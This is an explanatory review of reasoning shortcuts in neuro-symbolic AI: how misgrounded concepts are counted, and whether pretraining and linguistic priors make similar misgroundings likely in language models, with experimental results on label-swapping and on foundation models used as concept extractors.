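# Where the comparison between neuro-symbolic concept shortcuts and language model reasoning breaks down

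## What is a concept shortcut, and why compare it with language model reasoning?

A neuro-symbolic predictor is a machine-learning model that reaches its answer in two steps. First, a neural network called the concept extractor turns a raw input, such as a photograph, into a short list of concepts, which are intermediate properties with names like "pedestrian" or "the digit 4". An inference layer then derives the answer from those concepts using a logical formula that people wrote in advance, called the knowledge, or K. The design is attractive because people can inspect the logic. If the model stops a car, an engineer can see which concepts were active and which rule led from them to the decision. In many versions, the answer also cannot violate K.

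The first step can go wrong because of how the model is trained. Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so developers usually train the whole model on inputs paired with correct answers, without labels showing which images contain a pedestrian. The person who wrote K chose the name "pedestrian", but the network learns the grounding, or mapping from inputs to the concept, from whatever helps it get the right answers. A grounding that differs from what people mean by the name is a misgrounding. Researchers call a misgrounding that still yields the right answers on the training data a reasoning shortcut.

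People now also use concept shortcuts to illustrate the larger worry that a capable language model might reason coherently and answer correctly using concepts that do not match ours. Whether the comparison is a good one depends on how concept shortcuts work in neuro-symbolic systems.

### The driving example

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a July 2026 overview by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, opens with a self-driving car. The car's knowledge K is a single rule: stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go. Because the rule treats the two concepts alike, a model whose "red light" concept fires for pedestrians as well as red lights will still stop exactly when it should, and will be as accurate as a model that distinguishes the two. More data does not help, even if it includes every combination of lights and pedestrians, because both models give the same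 answer on every frame.

The problem appears when somebody reuses the extractor under a different rule. Suppose it is used in an autonomous ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency. A pedestrian steps onto the road, the extractor reports a red light, the new rule permits crossing, and the ambulance drives on, even though each logical step is valid. A less visible problem is that the original car would give a red light as its reason for stopping for a pedestrian. And if an engineer formally proved that the car always stops for pedestrians, the proof would apply to whatever the network labels "pedestrian", which may not include the people on the road.

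Concept shortcuts don't matter if the only aim is accurate answers that obey K on familiar data, as Marconato and colleagues note. They cause harm only when the concepts are combined with a new rule, when someone reads the explanations, or when some other use depends on what the concepts mean.

The problem also occurs with real driving footage. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained DeepProbLog, a predictor that reasons by probabilistic logic, on dashcam frames with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and misses. The model scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Some of that gap comes from the difficulty of recognising the concepts in images, because an extractor trained directly on concept labels reached only 60.3. The remaining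 21 points or so are a fairer estimate of the loss from not having concept labels. Over ten runs, the action score varied by 0.1 and the concept score by 6.2, so models that predicted actions almost equally well had learned concepts of quite different quality.

### Counting the shortcuts

In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training answers as well as any model can but differs from the true concepts. A shortcut is therefore an optimum of training, so neither longer training nor more examples of the same kind can remove it.

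The definition also makes shortcuts countable. Describe a scene by its true combination of concept values, g. A concept map, α, gives the combination that the extractor reports when the true one is g. An extractor that grounds everything as intended has the identity map, which reports g for g. Let β be the inference layer, which K fixes, and let supp(G) be the support, the set of combinations that occur in the training data. A map fits if the answer derived from the reported combination equals the answer derived from the true one, for every combination in the support. The number of shortcuts is the number of learnable maps that fit, minus one for the intended map:

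number of shortcuts = Σ 1{ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in supp(G) } − 1

The sum runs over every map α in A, the family of maps the extractor can learn. The term 1{…} equals 1 if α meets the condition and 0 otherwise. The 2023 version of the formula leaves out the subtraction, so its totals include the intended map and are one higher. With the subtraction, any result above zero means the task allows shortcuts.

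In a small example, there are two binary concepts, C1 and C2, and the training data includes all four combinations of their values. The answer is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the values differ and 0 if they agree. An unrestricted extractor can map each combination to any of the four, so there are 4^4 = 256 possible maps. To keep the answer right, it must map each combination to one with the same XOR, so 00 and 11 can each go to 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 can each go to 01 or 10. With two options for each of the four combinations, 2^4 = 16 maps remain. One is the identity, and the other 15 are shortcuts.

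Three of the 15 shortcuts only rename the concepts or their values. One exchanges the two concepts, one exchanges the values 0 and 1, and one does both. These three preserve all the information, so a person with a few labelled examples could recover the intended concepts by relabelling. The other 12 map at least two different combinations of values to the same combination, and no relabelling can undo that. Marconato and colleagues describe a map in which 00 and 11 both become 00, while 01 and 10 both become 01. Under this map, C1 is always 0 and C2 is the answer. The extractor has computed the XOR by itself, and the logical layer only copies C2 to the output. An observer would still see two named concepts and a correct derivation.

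If the answer is 2·C1 + C2 instead, the four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each answer comes from exactly one combination, so the identity is the only map that fits and there are no shortcuts. The table lists these counts and a few variations that follow from the same formula.

| Task with two binary concepts | Maps that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| XOR, all four combinations seen | 16 | 15 |
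| XOR, combination 11 never seen | 32 | 31 |
| XOR, objective forbids merging combinations | 4 | 3 |
| XOR, one extractor reads each bit separately | 2 | 1 |
| OR (the driving rule), all four seen | 27 | 26 |
| 2·C1 + C2, all four seen | 1 | 0 |

Four things control the count: the knowledge, the support, the training objective and the family of learnable maps.

The number of combinations that share an answer depends on the knowledge. Under the driving rule, three of the four combinations mean "stop", and each of them can map to any of the three, which gives 3^3 = 27 maps. In general, an answer with M possible sources multiplies the number of fitting maps by M^M. The count therefore grows very quickly when a rule has many ways of reaching the same answer, as most useful rules do.

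The number of conditions a map has to meet depends on the support, meaning the combinations that occur in training. If 11 never occurs, a map can send it anywhere, and the number of maps that solve XOR doubles. Similarly, in digit addition, a model trained only on 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9 can read the four digits as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and still get both sums right. If 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 are added, only the correct reading fits all four sums. When the support is small, a model can get nearly every answer right and nearly every concept wrong. Marconato and colleagues trained on 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits, and one type of predictor scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits.

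The training objective determines which maps count as optimal. One common addition is a reconstruction penalty, which penalizes the model for reconstructing the input poorly from its concepts. A model that has merged two different digits cannot reconstruct them well, so in the XOR task an ideal penalty removes the 12 merging maps but leaves the three renamings. Direct concept labels are the strongest addition. If they cover every concept in every combination, only the identity remains.

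Which maps a model can learn depends on its architecture. If the same extractor reads each bit separately, it has four options: report the bit, flip it, always output 0, or always output 1. The constant options get some XOR answers wrong, so flipping is the only shortcut. It gets every answer right because two flipped bits differ exactly when the originals do. The simplest illustration in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) is a model that reads every handwritten 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, yet classifies all inputs correctly.

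The formula shows that shortcuts exist, but not whether training finds them. Marconato and colleagues tested this in their 2023 paper with a three-bit XOR task, which admits 65,535 shortcuts if the extractor is unrestricted. For each of three neuro-symbolic systems, they trained models until they had 30 with near-perfect likelihood, and every one of those models had acquired a shortcut. When they forced the extractor to process each bit separately, none had. The task is a toy, but because the models received the true bits as input, the shortcuts can't be blamed on difficulty in perceiving the concepts. Nothing in the training pushed the models towards the intended map. The remedy is hard to apply when the input doesn't divide neatly by concept. A pair of digits splits naturally into two images, but a dashcam frame doesn't come with the pedestrians in one half and the traffic lights in the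 other.

The count covers only deterministic maps, in which a given true combination always produces the same report, but a predictor may also spread its probability over several maps. For the common probabilistic predictors, under the theory's assumptions, a count of zero rules out these mixtures too. The count also becomes hard to compute as concepts are added. Two binary concepts allow 256 maps, and three allow almost 17 million. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) prove in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* that exact counting is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in the counting class #P. Their totals are not comparable with the 15 above because by default they count only one-to-one maps. Bortolotti and colleagues provide a tool that approximates the count for larger tasks.

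### Three failures that are easy to confuse

A car that drives through a red light has given a wrong answer, and an accuracy score will show it.

A car can also stop correctly by relying on a surface cue. Suppose most "stop" frames in the training data show wet roads, and an ordinary neural network has learned to brake on wet roads. It uses neither the concept of a red light nor that of a pedestrian. It will fail to brake at a red light on a dry road, so more varied data can both reveal the problem and fix much of it.

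The car with the misgrounded concept stops correctly, uses its concepts, and applies K without error, but its "red light" concept also includes people. More varied data may not fix this, since the XOR task has 15 shortcuts even when the data include every combination. Marconato and colleagues connect this to Stevan Harnad's 1990 work on how symbols get their meaning. Harnad distinguished discrimination, giving different things different symbols, from identification, giving each thing the symbol people use for it. A predictor with a shortcut discriminates well enough for its task but fails at identification.

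In multi-hop question answering, where a model has to combine several pieces of evidence, the term "reasoning shortcut" instead means reaching the right answer through a surface cue. The overview's example is a question about the birthplace of the author of *The Lord of the Rings*, with the hint that the city lies in the Orange Free State. The intended route goes from the book to Tolkien and from Tolkien to Bloemfontein, but a model can skip Tolkien and pick Bloemfontein because it matches the hint. According to Marconato and colleagues, Jiang and Bansal found in 2019 that models trained on certain multi-hop datasets often do this. Such a model may have an ordinary understanding of "author" and "birthplace" and just not use it, so keyword matching in a language model is not evidence of misgrounding. The overview suggests a possible link between these shortcuts and joint reasoning shortcuts,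 in which a model learns its rules as well as its concepts, but leaves the link to future work.

### The comparison as an argument

Put as an argument, the comparison with language models has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Training puts pressure on a model's answers to be right and on its reasoning to be consistent.
2. Training puts no direct pressure on what the concepts in that reasoning refer to.
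3. Different groundings can produce the same answers on everything that occurs in training.
4. So a model may come to reason consistently over concepts that differ from the ones people read into its words, and neither its accuracy nor its consistency will give this away.

For a neuro-symbolic predictor trained on answers alone, the first two premises hold by construction, and the counting formula shows when the third does. For a language model, all three have to be argued for. The first fits best with outcome-reward training, which is reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer. It fits less well with pretraining on large bodies of text, where a model is also penalized for using a word where people would not, and this weakens the second premise too. The third is plausible, but nobody can check it with the formula until someone specifies the concepts and rules.

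The argument also assumes, usually without stating it, that the answer depends on the input only through the concepts. This is true of a neuro-symbolic predictor. Whatever the network's "red light" concept actually detects, that concept made the car stop. A language model has no such bottleneck. It may write a chain of thought, the intermediate text before its answer, but the words in that text need not be what produced the answer. If a word there doesn't have its usual meaning, the text could be faulty and the underlying reasoning sound, or the reverse.

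The people who developed the theory are careful about how far it applies. Bortolotti and colleagues call reasoning shortcuts "not well-defined" for purely neural models, since such models do not encode any knowledge explicitly. They still measure concept quality in these models, because a filter in an image network could learn to respond to both red lights and pedestrians. Takemura and colleagues place systems without explicit symbolic constraints outside the scope of their results. Marconato and colleagues list it as an open question whether foundation models, large models pretrained on broad data, suffer from reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, and they expect that the theory would need extending first. The comparison with language models is therefore an analogy. Theorems and experiments support the neuro-symbolic side, but the resemblance to language models still has to be justified.

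### Where it might break

The analogy could fail in four obvious places, each corresponding to a different part of the counting formula. This correspondence is an interpretation that doesn't appear in any of the papers named above.

- Pretrained word meanings bear on A, the family of learnable maps. A language model has met "pedestrian" in a great many sentences before anyone trains it on a task. This linguistic prior may put most misgroundings out of practical reach, or at least tilt training towards the intended one. The formula gives every learnable map the same weight and has no term for a head start, although the overview does expect pretraining to do some of the work of concept labels.
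- An open vocabulary bears on the map α itself. The formula presupposes one finite list of concepts, the same for the world and for the model. If a model can use any word or coin a new one, it is unclear what α maps from and to. The "minus one" becomes doubtful as well, because there may be no single intended map to subtract.
- The missing knowledge base bears on β. The condition β(α(g)) = β(g) uses the same fixed rule on both sides. A language model learns its rules, so the β on the left can differ from the β on the right, and a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong concept. This makes the formula harder to apply, but it hardly reassures, since it lets in more solutions.
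- Scale bears on supp(G), the support. Every further combination in the training data is one more condition that a map has to meet, so with A held fixed the count can fall but never rise. A larger network may also be able to learn more maps, which enlarges A and works in the opposite direction.

According to the counterargument, some of these differences may reduce the number of misgroundings, but greater capability makes the remaining ones harder to notice. This doesn't change any term of the formula, which gives only the number of maps that survive training, not how anyone would discover them. By definition, a surviving map agrees with the intended one on every training answer, so as the support widens, any remaining differences must lie in cases further from ordinary use. An engineer could have thought in advance of the case that separated the two maps for the self-driving car, an ambulance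 on an emergency call. For a model trained on far more situations than any engineer can list, there might be far fewer surviving maps, but the separating case might be much harder to guess.

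## Does pretraining fix what words mean before reasoning is trained?

When a neuro-symbolic predictor starts training, usually nothing connects the symbol "pedestrian" to pedestrians. The engineer who wrote the rule could have called it "C2" without changing the training. A language model starts its reasoning training with a linguistic prior, so it can already predict fairly well where people would use "pedestrian". This is the strongest reason to doubt that concept shortcuts carry over to language models. If the model learns what a word means before it is rewarded for right answers, it may never have to learn the meaning from those rewards.

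### What pretraining might contribute

Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to unintentionally provide some of the benefit of two known remedies for reasoning shortcuts. The first, concept supervision, gives the model labels for the concepts themselves. The second, multi-task learning, trains one extractor on several tasks, so a grounding must produce the right answers in all of them.

The digit example from the previous section shows how adding tasks can rule out wrong readings. A model trained only on 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9 can read the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6. If the model must also say whether the first digit is larger than the second, that reading fails, because 4 is larger than 1 but 2 is smaller than 3. Reading the digits as 1, 4, 3 and 6 still works. Asking for the product along with the sum rules out more readings, since only 2 and 3 add up to 5 and multiply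 to 6, and only 4 and 5 add up to 9 and multiply to 20. Marconato and colleagues treat the sum and product together as enough to fix the correct reading. But with just these two examples, a model could still swap 2 with 3, or 4 with 5, because order affects neither result. Adding the comparison to the sum and product leaves only the correct reading.

Pretraining might do the same on a far larger scale. The argument in the overview is about models trained on captioned images, which probably have to keep elementary concepts such as colour and shape apart to match a vast number of pictures to their descriptions. Something similar should hold for text. A model whose concept of "pedestrian" also covered red lights would assign too much probability to text about pedestrians turning green, so it would predict words less accurately.

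Marconato and colleagues offer this as a conjecture. They call it "quite likely" that some concepts separate in this way, but they report no experiment testing whether pretraining reduces the number of shortcuts. They also urge caution, partly because pretrained models still fail to identify some basic visual concepts.

### How far an anchor reaches

An anchor is anything that ties a concept to its intended grounding without relying on the task's answers. The simplest anchor is a concept label, and the XOR task shows the effect of each label.

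The 16 maps that fit XOR with an unrestricted extractor come from two options for each of the four combinations. Labeling one combination, such as 00, with its true value leaves it only one option, which halves the number of maps to eight. One of the eight is the intended map, so seven shortcuts remain. A second label leaves three shortcuts, a third leaves one, and a fourth leaves none. Ruling out every shortcut takes a label for every combination, because what the model learns about 00 doesn't restrict how it maps 01.

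The result changes if the extractor has some structure. When the same extractor reads each bit separately, a single labelled bit rules out the only shortcut.

| Combinations labelled | Shortcuts, unrestricted extractor | Shortcuts, merging forbidden | Shortcuts, each bit read separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| One | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 3 | 1 or 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

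The "1 or 0" in the middle column depends on which two combinations are labeled. If they are 00 and 11, which have the same answer, the model can still swap 01 and 10. Labeling one combination from each answer group removes every shortcut.

An anchor can also fail to rule out any shortcuts. Under the driving rule, "go" is correct only when the road is empty and there is no red light, so the answers already settle that combination. Labelling it leaves all 26 shortcuts in place, whereas labelling a scene with a pedestrian and no red light reduces them to eight.

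How much an anchor fixes therefore depends on how far the model generalises from it. Marconato and colleagues make the same point about concept supervision in general, noting that a flexible enough extractor can fit every labelled combination and still get the others wrong. They also describe a method that needs fewer labels, which compares each new input with a few labelled examples, or prototypes, of each concept. If the inputs for each concept form well-separated clusters inside the network, a few prototypes can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling does. Concept supervision and prototypes both eliminated the shortcuts in the simpler benchmarks that the overview lists, but neither did so on the dashcam data.

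A language model has some of this helpful structure. It uses the same word in thousands of settings, so what it learns about "pedestrian" in a news report can carry over to a driving task, much as a bit reader's label carries over from one combination to another. This transfer is limited because the model also learns that words change meaning with context. In many online games, a "tank" is a player who absorbs damage for the group, and what the model has learned about armoured vehicles doesn't help much there.

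A linguistic prior also differs from a label in being a matter of degree. It makes some groundings more likely without excluding the rest. How much that helps is easiest to see for an idealised learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

odds after training = odds before training × (fit of the intended map ÷ fit of the shortcut)

For a reasoning shortcut, the two fits are equal, so the fraction is 1 and training doesn't change the odds. If all 16 XOR maps are equally likely at the start, the extractor has a one-in-16 chance of ending with the intended one. If pretraining had put the odds at 99 to 1 in favour of the intended map, they would still be 99 to 1 after a million examples. When two groundings fit the task equally well, even a fairly weak prior determines which one the extractor is more likely to learn.

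Real networks only roughly resemble this learner. Training may favour whichever grounding is easier to compute, and the fraction moves away from 1 as soon as a shortcut is rewarded slightly more than the intended concept. But the formula does distinguish a prior's effect when the evidence is neutral from its effect when the evidence contradicts it. Nearly all the experiments concern the second case.

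### When examples contradict a label

A common way to measure a linguistic prior is to give a model examples that conflict with it. This uses in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class for tasks such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, and swapped the labels on a growing share of the examples. They scored the models' answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the swap would keep its usual accuracy, and one that followed it would fall well below the 50% expected from guessing.

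The strongest models followed the swapped labels. When the team reversed every label, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, scored against the original labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models hardly changed. With "foo" and "bar" in place of "positive" and "negative", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, which suggests that the small models had been relying on what the label words usually mean.

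To score 22.5%, the model had to give the opposite label almost four times out of five, which required telling positive reviews from negative ones nearly as well as before. The low score therefore doesn't mean that it had lost the concept of a positive review. It had changed which word it attached to which class, which in the XOR task would count as renaming the concepts rather than merging them.

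Later training can strengthen or weaken the prior. With swapped labels, accuracy fell as low as 31% in Google's PaLM models, but it never dropped below guessing in the versions trained to follow instructions. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes a further round of training that makes models treat labels as arbitrary symbols. This restored the ability to follow swapped labels, even though the training data contained none.

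These models are now old, and newer results on small open models are mixed. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight examples and concluded that such prompts cannot override what label words mean. On a standard set of film reviews, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy was 92.5% when the examples had correct labels and 47.4% when they had swapped labels. About half its answers followed the swap, so the model had neither kept its usual reading of the labels nor adopted the new one. The paper's headline figure, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, adds no evidence because it counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped label, which is impossible.

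*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports the opposite result: every model tested learned label-swapped tasks from the prompt, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. The tasks and scoring differ, so neither result refutes the other, but together they are evidence against a fixed limit at small sizes. The number of examples probably matters too. Krishna Kumar used at most eight, while Wei and colleagues used 32 for a two-way task. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) found that 16 examples greatly raised the probability that vision-language models gave to correct counts that conflicted with what they had learned about the world. Many of those counts started with a probability near zero.

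The prompts in these experiments contain evidence for the unusual meaning, so this flexibility shouldn't be read as a threat to grounding. The data behind a reasoning shortcut contain no evidence either way, so a model that gives up the ordinary use of "positive" after 32 contrary examples might keep it indefinitely when nothing contradicts it. Swapped labels measure how hard it is to move a prior, but they don't settle whether the prior prevents shortcuts. Testing this would require training a pretrained model on answers alone, in a task with a known set of shortcuts, and checking which grounding it ends up with.

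### When a familiar word has an unfamiliar meaning

A strong prior keeps a word correctly grounded only if the word's usual meaning is the intended one, and people often intend an unusual meaning. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in an exhibit. A model that reads the word in its ordinary, broader sense misgrounds it in that contract because of the prior.

Wu and Xiao (2026) measured this in *When Local Definitions Are Missing* with multiple-choice questions about invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The terms were common words with a new meaning, made-up words, or common words in their usual sense. The models saw each question without the term's definition.

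| Type of term, definition withheld | Errors, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Errors, GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Made-up word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word, usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

GPT-6-astra made almost three times as many errors on redefined words as on made-up ones, so the familiar meaning seems to cause errors beyond those caused by the missing definition. If the missing definition were the only cause, made-up words should produce at least as many errors, since a model has no earlier knowledge of them. A model drafted the answer key, which makes the exact percentages less certain, but when two other models checked a sample of 20 of these questions against the source material, both supported the key on 18.

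The prior also does little to correct the errors it causes. When Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash to explain each term from its own knowledge before answering, accuracy rose only from 69.9% to 70.8%, because the explanations corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. With the real definition, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra missed, where 29% would be expected if their errors were independent. Similar linguistic priors could explain this overlap, although Wu and Xiao point out that some questions may be harder for all models.

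The best current models readily drop a word's usual meaning when the prompt tells them to, which is a recent change. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) included a task that redefines a symbol or word, for example by setting π to 462 and asking for its first digit. Every model series tested did better than guessing at its smallest size, but more than half did no better than guessing at their largest. Wu and Xiao reran 1,244 of these items. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. Without the redefinition, both GPT models used the usual meaning on about 98% of the items, so for these two models it is a very reliable default that one explicit sentence can override.

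In weaker models, the effect of that one sentence is easier to undo. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct redefinitions for 870 ordered pairs of words. For example, the model might be told to interpret "letter" as "mouse", then asked to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something small and grey. Averaged over all pairs, the redefinition raised the probability of the new word ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59% and cut that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. But when a single ordinary sentence about a mouse came between the instruction and the question, the model went back to preferring "mouse". Without the instruction, one strange sentence in which a letter ate crumbs had almost no effect.

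A prior can interfere with reasoning even when a model has been told that a word has a special meaning. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) replaced the digits and operators of simple additions with other symbols and gave the models a table for translating them back. With the right table, the words "what is the capital of France, answer in one word" stand for 34825 + 6071. The team tested five additions at each level of difficulty, ten times each.

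| Symbols in the sum | GPT-4o | DeepSeek r1 | DeepSeek v3 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 94% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Random words | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Words forming a statement | 82% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Words forming a question with a one-word answer | 40% | 40% | 88% | 94% |

The percentages are the share of runs with the correct sum. Random words were almost as easy to use as random letters, so the meanings of individual words made little difference. Accuracy fell much more when the words together formed a question. GPT-4o never answered that question in its ordinary sense, but attempted the addition every time and usually got it wrong.

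De Leeuw and colleagues take this as evidence that language models don't really reason, but that claim goes well beyond the data. Two of the four models, one a reasoning model and one not, were hardly affected, and all four are far from current. Some of the sentences also contain the phrase "answer in one word", which could discourage a model from writing out its working, and the team acknowledges that this wording could affect the results. The experiment also doesn't show that any model had the wrong concept of a capital or of France. If anything, the models had trouble setting the ordinary concepts aside.

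These findings suggest that the linguistic prior does anchor words, but to their common use rather than to the meaning a particular task or document requires. For ordinary concepts such as "pedestrian", common use is what people want, so the analogy with neuro-symbolic shortcuts is much weaker. The analogy holds better for specialised terms, for new categories that the training text barely covers, and for words whose everyday sense is close to the intended one but not the same. Even for ordinary words, pretraining doesn't fix meanings permanently, because reward training could still weaken the prior.

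### Can text alone supply a grounding?

The argument so far has assumed that text can connect a word to things in the world, which many philosophers and linguists doubt. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. His answer was to ground a basic set of symbols through the senses and define the others in terms of them. Somebody who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn what "zebra" means from a description.

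This resembles the anchored XOR task. Relations between words rule out many ways of matching words to things, but a matching that swapped things consistently could leave every sentence unchanged, just as flipping both bits leaves every XOR answer unchanged. A few anchors outside the text could then settle what many words refer to, provided the relations carry the anchors' effect to other words.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning, which they define as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. In their thought experiment, a very intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. When the other person is attacked by a bear and asks what to do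 with some sticks, the octopus has no useful reply, because it has never connected those words with any object. Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn meaning if its training data included more than form.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière disagree in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), where they separate several senses of "grounding" and argue that the relevant one is reference, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about. On their account, an internal state can refer to something if it carries information about that thing and if learning has shaped it to do so. Text can provide the information, since people write about the world partly in response to it. Training on human feedback can help shape the state for that role, because people judge answers partly by whether they are true. On this view, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient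 for reference. Ellie Pavlick is more cautious in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023). She argues that it is too early to rule out grounding in these models, and that researchers should examine the models' internal representations instead of judging by the form of the training data.

A word that refers to nothing can't refer to the wrong thing. If Bender and Koller are right, the word "pedestrian" in a text-only model refers to nothing, so the model has a problem, but not misgrounding. If Mollo and Millière are right that the word can refer, it can also refer wrongly, which makes it possible for language models to have concept shortcuts.

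The sceptical position doesn't remove the risk in practice. Once somebody connects a language model to a camera or lets it control a vehicle, some inputs will lead it to use the word "pedestrian" and others won't. Whatever philosophers conclude about reference, this pattern is a grounding in the sense that matters for the self-driving car, and people can compare it with the grounding they intended. If a system receives only text, they have to make the comparison using descriptions of pedestrians.

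Text may also anchor some parts of a concept better than others. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. The models resembled people most on features that have little to do with the senses or movement, such as how pleasant a word is, less on sensory features, and least on motor ones, such as how much an action involves the legs. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual features. A text-only model might therefore represent a pedestrian's legal rights well but how a pedestrian moves less well. Ratings are only an indirect test, though, because a model could rate "pedestrian" oddly for leg movement and still pick out every pedestrian in a written description of a street.

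## Do pretrained models name the right concepts when they replace the trained extractor?

Experiments with swapped labels show how easily a prompt can change a word's usual meaning. A more direct test of the analogy keeps the logical program of a neuro-symbolic predictor and replaces only the concept extractor with a pretrained model that has not been trained on the task. If that model outputs the right concepts, pretraining has supplied the groundings that the task's answers couldn't. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) ran this test on five tasks in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*.

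### The same program with a different extractor

Stein and colleagues used two conventional systems, Scallop and ISED, as baselines. Both train a neural extractor through a fixed program, with only the final answers as labels. The alternative, which the team calls neuro-symbolic prompting, prompts a foundation model for each concept, and the program computes the answer from the model's outputs. The table gives the best score of each type, as of May 2025.

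| Task | Concepts the program needs | Best trained system | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum5: add five handwritten digits | Digits | 97.5% (Scallop) | 86.0% (GPT-4o) |
| HWF5: evaluate handwritten arithmetic | Digits and operators | 96.6% (Scallop) | 71.0% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Leaf: identify a plant from a photo of a leaf | Edge, shape and texture | 82.3% (ISED) | 50.9% (GPT-4o) |
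| CLEVR: answer questions about pictured objects | Size, shape, colour and material | 75.0% (Scallop) | 90.0% (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) |
| CLUTRR: work out how two people in a text are related | Family relations | 40.0% (Scallop) | 79.0% (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) |

The trained systems did better on three tasks and worse on two. The prompted models might have done slightly better overall if the team had not limited GPT-4o to Sum5 and Leaf to save money.

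These scores measure final answers, and one wrong concept can make an answer that depends on several wrong. If errors on the five digits are independent and never cancel, 86% of sums correct means about 97% of digits correct, since 0.97^5 is roughly 0.86. The same calculation gives about 99.5% for Scallop. GPT-4o therefore read handwritten digits less accurately than a specialised network, but it still gave almost all of them the right number.

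CLUTRR is the only one of the five tasks with text input, so it is the closest to ordinary language model reasoning. The prompted model nearly doubled Scallop's score on it. A related result suggests that naming the relations wasn't the main difficulty. Gemini 2.0 Flash with the program stayed accurate as questions required more steps, but did worse when it reasoned through the whole question in a chain of thought.

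Larger models generally narrowed the gap. In the Qwen2.5-VL series, going from 3 to 7 to 72 billion parameters raised accuracy from 7.5% to 59.5% to 79.0% on Sum5, and from 25% to 65% to 90% on CLEVR. But the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model scored 17.8% on Leaf, below the 25.5% of the 11-billion version, and the largest InternVL model got no HWF5 expressions right, while a smaller one got 14%.

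Unlike Scallop, the prompted models also received a few labelled examples of the concepts, such as five digits with their values or nine leaves with their shapes. These examples are anchors, so the experiment tests pretraining plus a little concept supervision.

Stein and colleagues then added 3% random (Gaussian) noise to the image pixels. The trained system's accuracy fell by 21 points on HWF5 and 11 on Leaf, while the prompted system's fell by 6 on both. On Sum5, the noise made the trained system less accurate than the prompted one, even though the digits were still easy to see. The team takes this as evidence that task training overfits to the details of a dataset. This kind of overfitting is separate from misgrounding, though, because an extractor that reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian could do so just as consistently in noisy images.

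### What "symbol hallucination" measures

Scallop's higher scores on some tasks don't establish that its concepts were better. Stein and colleagues looked at the questions that Scallop got right and Gemini, when prompted, got wrong. On these questions, Scallop's concepts matched the true ones 0% of the time on CLUTRR, 14% on CLEVR and 16% on Leaf, where the figure is based on human judgement.

Symbol hallucination is a mismatch in which the trained extractor outputs something that doesn't appear to be in the input, and the program turns it into the correct answer. The term is broader than "reasoning shortcut", which covers only cases where the true concepts would also have given the right answer. Symbol hallucination also includes cases where the program is faulty or incomplete and only false concepts lead to the right answer. In one CLUTRR example, Gemini extracted the family relations correctly,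 but the program couldn't derive an answer from them. Scallop output the false relation that Benjamin was Timothy's son and got the question right.

The choice of questions lowers the percentages. If the program fails on the true concepts, an extractor can get the answer right only by reporting something false, so every such question in the sample automatically counts against Scallop. If all the selected CLUTRR questions were like the Benjamin example, the match would have to be 0%.

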